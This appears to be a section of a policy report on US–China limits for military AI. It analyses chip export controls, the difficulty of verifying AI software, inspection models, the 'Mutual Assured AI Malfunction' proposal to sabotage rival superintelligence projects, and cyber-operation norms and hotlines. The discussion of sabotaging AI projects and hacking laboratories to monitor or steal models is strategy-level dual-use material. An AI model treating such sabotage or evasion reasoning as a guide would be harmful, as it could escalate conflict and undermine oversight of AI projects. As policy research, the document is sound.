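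Delays at Moonshot don't directly delay China's army. Software that guides a drone to a tank can run on a small chip, and an army can train it without a flagship model. Large language models for planning, intelligence and hacking need much more computing power. Chip controls may therefore restrain AI hacking more than they restrain autonomous weapons. If so, they would also make hacking a slightly less useful alternative for a government that had accepted limits on its weapons.

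### How chip controls affect an arms agreement

Export controls make an agreement harder to reach. US officials told the Los Angeles Times that they would not negotiate over the controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to contain China. Daniel Remler, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, called the controls "the key obstacle to China's AI progress" and expected Chinese officials to raise them anyway. At the September summit, Washington refused to discuss chips and the two sides made no progress on rare earths, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump-Xi meeting just kicked can down the road* (2026).

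Export controls and sanctions also affect what each side would want from a limit on military AI. A government that is behind because its rival has cut off its chips will suspect that a cap is meant to keep it there, while one that is ahead may think it can slow its rival through trade without restraining its own forces. China's economic pressure also falls partly on weapons production, because when Beijing suspended its ban on mineral exports, it kept a separate prohibition on exports to American military users.

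Yet a chokepoint could help enforce an agreement, because a government that broke its promise could lose access to something valuable. The threat is weaker if much of that access has already been cut off. Suppose China would gain 10 units from secretly breaking a limit and would lose chips worth 30 if caught. It does better by complying as long as the chance of being caught is above one in three. But if Washington already withholds chips worth 25, China has only 5 left to lose, and even certain detection would not deter it from cheating.

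Washington could restore the threat by offering to sell more chips in return for compliance, but it hasn't made that offer. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested China might buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Sales would then depend on the chip's age rather than on what China does with its weapons. Older chips may also not appeal much to China. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026) reported that none of the H200s approved for sale had been delivered by mid-May. According to TechRadar, Bessent said in November that orders were scarce because China was building its own chips.

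Any offer to lift chip controls would also have to be believable. Russia had stopped restricting emigration by the early 1990s, but Congress did not exempt it from the Jackson–Vanik amendment's trade restrictions until 2012, in a law that also imposed new sanctions. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether chip controls would end any sooner.

The information that export controls gather (the panopticon effect) may be more useful than their power to deny China chips (the chokepoint effect). The November rule requires chip sellers to learn who uses foreign data centres, and some sellers must report to BIS every month. Senators have also proposed that the Commerce Department track individual chips. Such records could show roughly how much computing power Chinese companies use abroad, but not whether they are training civilian or military systems. If the controls push China towards Huawei's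 chips, the records will also cover a shrinking share of the computing power China uses.

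## Checking AI limits and widening them to cyber operations

Chip records can't show whether an army lets a machine order a strike. To find that out, a rival needs either permission to inspect the army's computers or a way to break into them. A limit on military AI could therefore increase hacking even if no engineers moved from military AI to cyber operations.

### Why software is hard to check

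Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. The 1987 INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They point out that AI has no equivalent test, because nobody can yet examine a model and prove to every expert's satisfaction what it will do. Human control may be harder still to confirm. A single software setting could determine whether a drone waits for approval, and its owner can change that setting after the inspectors leave.

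Some partial checks exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a data centre's power use may show whether it is training a model or running one, though this is too coarse to enforce rules on particular kinds of AI. Inspectors could also search for undeclared data centres, but developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical checks aren't feasible yet, but that physical access to data centres could often replace them. All these methods suit rules on the largest models, but they would probably miss the software in a drone, which needs far less computing power.

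The remaining way to check compliance is spying. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would each use their own intelligence services to do this. The draft includes a promise, taken from the ABM Treaty, not to interfere with the other side's "national technical means", meaning satellites, signals collection and other remote sensing. A government can keep that promise by leaving its missile silos uncovered, but it can hardly promise to leave holes in its networks for a rival's hackers, since criminals and other governments would use them too.

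The extra hacking would probably be modest, because governments already spy on each other's AI projects. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney expects China to track American AI closely and doubts that American security could prevent it. If a limit removed 60 units of weapons spending and added three units of hacking to check compliance, the displacement ratio from these checks would be only 0.05. But an intruder who can read a military network can often damage it too, and the victim can't tell whether the intruder came to spy or to do damage.

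### Enough inspection, but not too much

Rivals seldom agree to arms limits, even when the limits would save them both money. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, which a government could remove by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments refuse because inspectors would learn too much, such as how to attack a base they visit to look for banned weapons.

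In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other tries to catch it. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the other state detects one that hasn't yet succeeded. Cheating costs k, and success brings a gain of G. The agreement saves the two states S between them, which the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheat loses that reward if the other state detects the programme, and also if the programme succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes public. Ignoring a small discount on future payoffs, the agreement deters cheating if

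[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

With invented values of 20 for S, 60 for G and 1 for k, the required chance of detection rises steeply as cheating gets quicker. The last column is based on the assumption that inspections thorough enough to raise the chance of detection above 50 per cent would reveal so many other secrets that the monitoring state would rather exploit them than keep the agreement.

| Chance that cheating succeeds in each period | Detection chance needed | Is an agreement possible? |
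|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | Yes |
| 20% | 44% | Yes, just |
| 30% | 79% | No |

If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. A state would need no inspectors if its own spies and satellites could provide the required monitoring.

Battleships fit this last case. They took years to build in open shipyards, so the naval powers could rely on spies and newspapers to check compliance with the 1922 treaty. The powers never agreed on limits for aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. Coe and Vaynman also argue that satellites made SALT I possible after a similar proposal had failed in 1964. For the INF Treaty, American negotiators dropped their demand for "anytime anywhere" inspections and proposed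 access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. It did so partly because the security service that had concealed the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it could expose him to attack. Saddam had reason to fear this, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman believe the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between proving disarmament and protecting Saddam. That seems too confident, because removing him had been official American policy since 1998 and some officials wanted him gone whatever inspectors found.

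Military AI has nearly every feature that makes the problem severe. Developers can copy and change it quickly, it resembles civilian software, and it is stored on computers that hold other secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, place AI in an arms control "dead zone" in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for instance by using distinct hardware or watermarks. Inspectors could then identify a military system without studying how it works, much as the INF sensor let them identify a missile.

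If this theory is right, displaced effort would often go into the activities that are hardest to observe, because governments tend to limit what they can see. A limit on large autonomous ships, for example, could push effort into software that outsiders cannot count, which would make the displacement hard to measure and prevent.

Better hackers could in principle make agreements easier by raising the chance of detecting violations without inspectors. But unlike satellite photography of missiles, hacking creates a risk of theft, because a hacker who gets far enough into a laboratory to check its work may be able to copy the model. Hacking therefore poses much of the same danger that makes governments refuse inspections.

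### Deterring a bid for AI dominance by sabotage

Hacking could also enforce a limit. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using it to deter governments from seeking dominance by building superintelligence first, though no government has yet accepted that limit. They expect that rivals would sabotage such a project rather than let its owner dominate them, and that governments that knew this would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Sabotage might begin with covert interference in a training run, move on to open cyberattacks and end with missile strikes on data centres.

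Under this plan, a government might hire more hackers because of the limit, which would raise the displacement ratio. But the hackers would not substitute for a forbidden weapon, and they would have nothing to sabotage as long as the rival complied.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that AI improves in small steps, so no single step clearly justifies an attack the way an unmistakable missile launch would. A rival might also hide its data centres or move its training elsewhere after an attack. The threat of sabotage may not be believable either. Chinese leaders might not dare to sabotage an American project, because in 2018 the first Trump administration left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

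Wildeford and Delaney also object that AI attacks would be hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage works by stopping a project, whether or not the victim knows who did it. They suggest drawing a red line at the point where large numbers of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, enough time to intervene. But a laboratory could keep people nominally in charge while machines did nearly all the work, and outsiders would have to decide how much human involvement counts, as with the Shenzhen understanding.

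Researchers at RAND raised a different problem, which is that a government loses its project whether it halts it or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well carry on. If a project is worth 100 and has a 20 per cent chance of surviving sabotage, carrying on is worth 20 on average and halting is worth nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the government would also have to pay to protect the project. If protection cost 30, carrying on would be worth −10. But if the project were worth 1,000, with the same odds and the same spending on protection, carrying on would be worth 170. The threat of sabotage is therefore weakest against a government that expects superintelligence to bring it enormous power, which is the kind of government Hendrycks and colleagues most want to stop.

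Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Mazarr also fears that each would watch the other so nervously that a mistake could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja think an AI race would create this danger anyway, and that agreeing on steps of escalation and improving inspections would reduce it. They are probably right that rivals would consider sabotage whether or not anyone endorsed it, but it is much less clear whether announcing the threat would calm them.

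Good computer security becomes a problem under this plan. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability would require each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would depend on missiles alone if the projects became very resistant to hacking. So governments would have a reason to leave their most important laboratories somewhat vulnerable, which would also help thieves.

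Hendrycks and Khoja compare their idea to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which isn't a very reassuring precedent. Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet damaged and expanded the programme, and in June 2025 the United States bombed it. Sabotage delayed the programme but didn't settle the dispute, even though Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make those projects harder to destroy. Such a promise would itself limit cyber operations. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making AI projects more resilient.

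### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed other limits on cyber operations in September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington. Both took part in a long-running unofficial dialogue on AI and security. Brookings published their proposals as *Advancing human control of military AI*.

Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems on its own, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition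 of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words for different amounts of automation. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Sisson's rule would make accidents less likely, since a malfunctioning system could not start an attack by itself. It would do little about displacement, because a ministry that moved forty engineers from drones to hacking could still use all forty as long as a person approved each serious attack. Approval would take only minutes, as it did in the 2025 campaign that used Claude.

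A ban on cyberattacks against infrastructure could do more, if it also covered attacks that people order. Sabotaging ports, railways and power stations is the form of hacking that comes closest to replacing an air strike, so the ban would rule out the substitute that a limit on strike weapons is most likely to encourage. States could still turn to spying, propaganda and economic pressure.

A ban on certain targets would also be easier to check than a rule about human approval. The victim of a cyberattack can see what happened to its computers but can't tell whether a person or a program gave the order. Confirming human approval would require access to the attacker's command systems, which raises the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Under a ban on attacking power stations, each country would mainly have to watch its own, without inspectors learning anyone's secrets. The victim would still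 have to find well-hidden malware and identify who put it there. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that covert attacks are hard to deter by threatening punishment, because the threat depends on knowing whom to punish.

These protections could conflict with MAIM. Data centres draw power from the same grids that Jiang wants to protect, and cutting the power is an obvious way to interrupt a training run. Governments would need to decide whether sabotaging a dangerous AI project violates the protections or is a legitimate way to enforce a limit.

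### What cyber norms and hotlines have achieved

Governments have promised before to spare infrastructure. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations on eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace. Under one of them, a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure by cyber means in breach of its obligations under international law. On 23 December the General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms. The same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

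One violation doesn't prove that the norms were useless, because there might have been more attacks without them. But they leave a large gap, because dormant malware damages nothing, and a government could plant it and still claim to respect the norm. American officials accuse China of planting malware in power, water and transport systems. According to China-US Focus, Timothy Haugh, then head of US Cyber Command, said the hackers wanted options for disrupting foreign military intervention in a crisis involving China. A stricter rule would have to ban planting malware as well, and Washington would presumably have to give up similar access of its own.

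A narrower promise had better results, at least for a while. In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its companies. FireEye, a security company, found that break-ins by Chinese groups fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by the spring of 2016. But the decline began in 2014, before the agreement, while Xi was reorganising the army and the United States was prosecuting Chinese officers. American officials later said that the theft had resumed, with China's civilian intelligence service doing more of it. The agreement may have shifted some hacking from the army to that service.

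Crisis channels have the more limited purpose of preventing misunderstandings. Washington used its hotline to Moscow during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, as War on the Rocks recounts. In 2016, three years after these channels were extended to cyber incidents, Obama used one to warn Putin about election interference. The message went out on 31 October, eight days before the vote. By then stolen emails had been appearing for months, and WikiLeaks kept publishing them until the election. Nobody has found evidence that Russia changed votes on election day. The warning may have helped prevent that, or Moscow may never have planned it. In any case, the interference was deliberate, so there was no misunderstanding to clear up.

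Jiang's hotline would be for cases where, for example, one country's defensive AI system responds automatically to suspicious activity and the other country's system mistakes the response for an attack. The first government could then tell the other that its software had acted without permission. But the call would have to get through quickly. The Straits Times cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who noted that Chinese officials refused American calls after a suspected Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Freeman thinks Chinese officials could take days to agree on a response. In a clash that lasts minutes, the hotline would therefore be useful only if Beijing let the officers who answer it speak before the leadership had met.

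### Narrow and broad limits

A narrow limit is easier to agree on but leaves more outlets for rivalry. In a hypothetical example, a narrow limit on weapons has a 60 per cent chance of acceptance and would remove 60 units of dangerous activity. A broad limit would remove the same 60 units and also prevent any of that activity from reappearing as hacking.

| Displacement ratio under the narrow limit | Net reduction if agreed | Expected reduction | Chance of acceptance the broad limit needs to do as well |
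|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 32.4 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 18 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 3.6 | 6% |

If a narrow limit would push little activity into cyber operations, a broad limit is worth holding out for only if it is almost as easy to negotiate. If nearly all the activity would move, holding out for the broad limit is better even if agreement is unlikely. These figures are based on the assumptions that a unit of hacking is as dangerous as a unit of weapons and that both limits would work as written. The second assumption favours the broad limit, because it would be much harder to check.

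Opinion on the US–China talks is similarly divided. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted the talks to aim for some constraints on both countries' AI development. Paul Triolo hoped for red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, among other things. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* judged both aims too ambitious for the next phase. That judgment seems right for a comprehensive agreement, since the two governments haven't even defined a "major" military operation.

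Governments could instead start with a narrow limit and add to it, as the naval powers did when they capped cruisers eight years after battleships. A ban on hacking nuclear command systems would be a sensible first addition. It would protect the most dangerous target and require no inspectors, and governments could still spy on nearly everything else. But giving up access to a rival's command systems would be a real sacrifice, because that access could be extremely valuable in a war, and each side would worry that the other had kept some.

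Influence operations would be much harder to add. Russia and China have long wanted international rules on "information security" that would cover political content as well as attacks on computers. Western governments have resisted because such rules could help justify censorship. A ban on covert foreign propaganda might avoid that dispute, but inspectors would have to establish who was behind an anonymous account, and AI has made such accounts very cheap to run. Economic coercion is easy to see, so it would need little inspection, but Washington has refused to negotiate over its chip controls.
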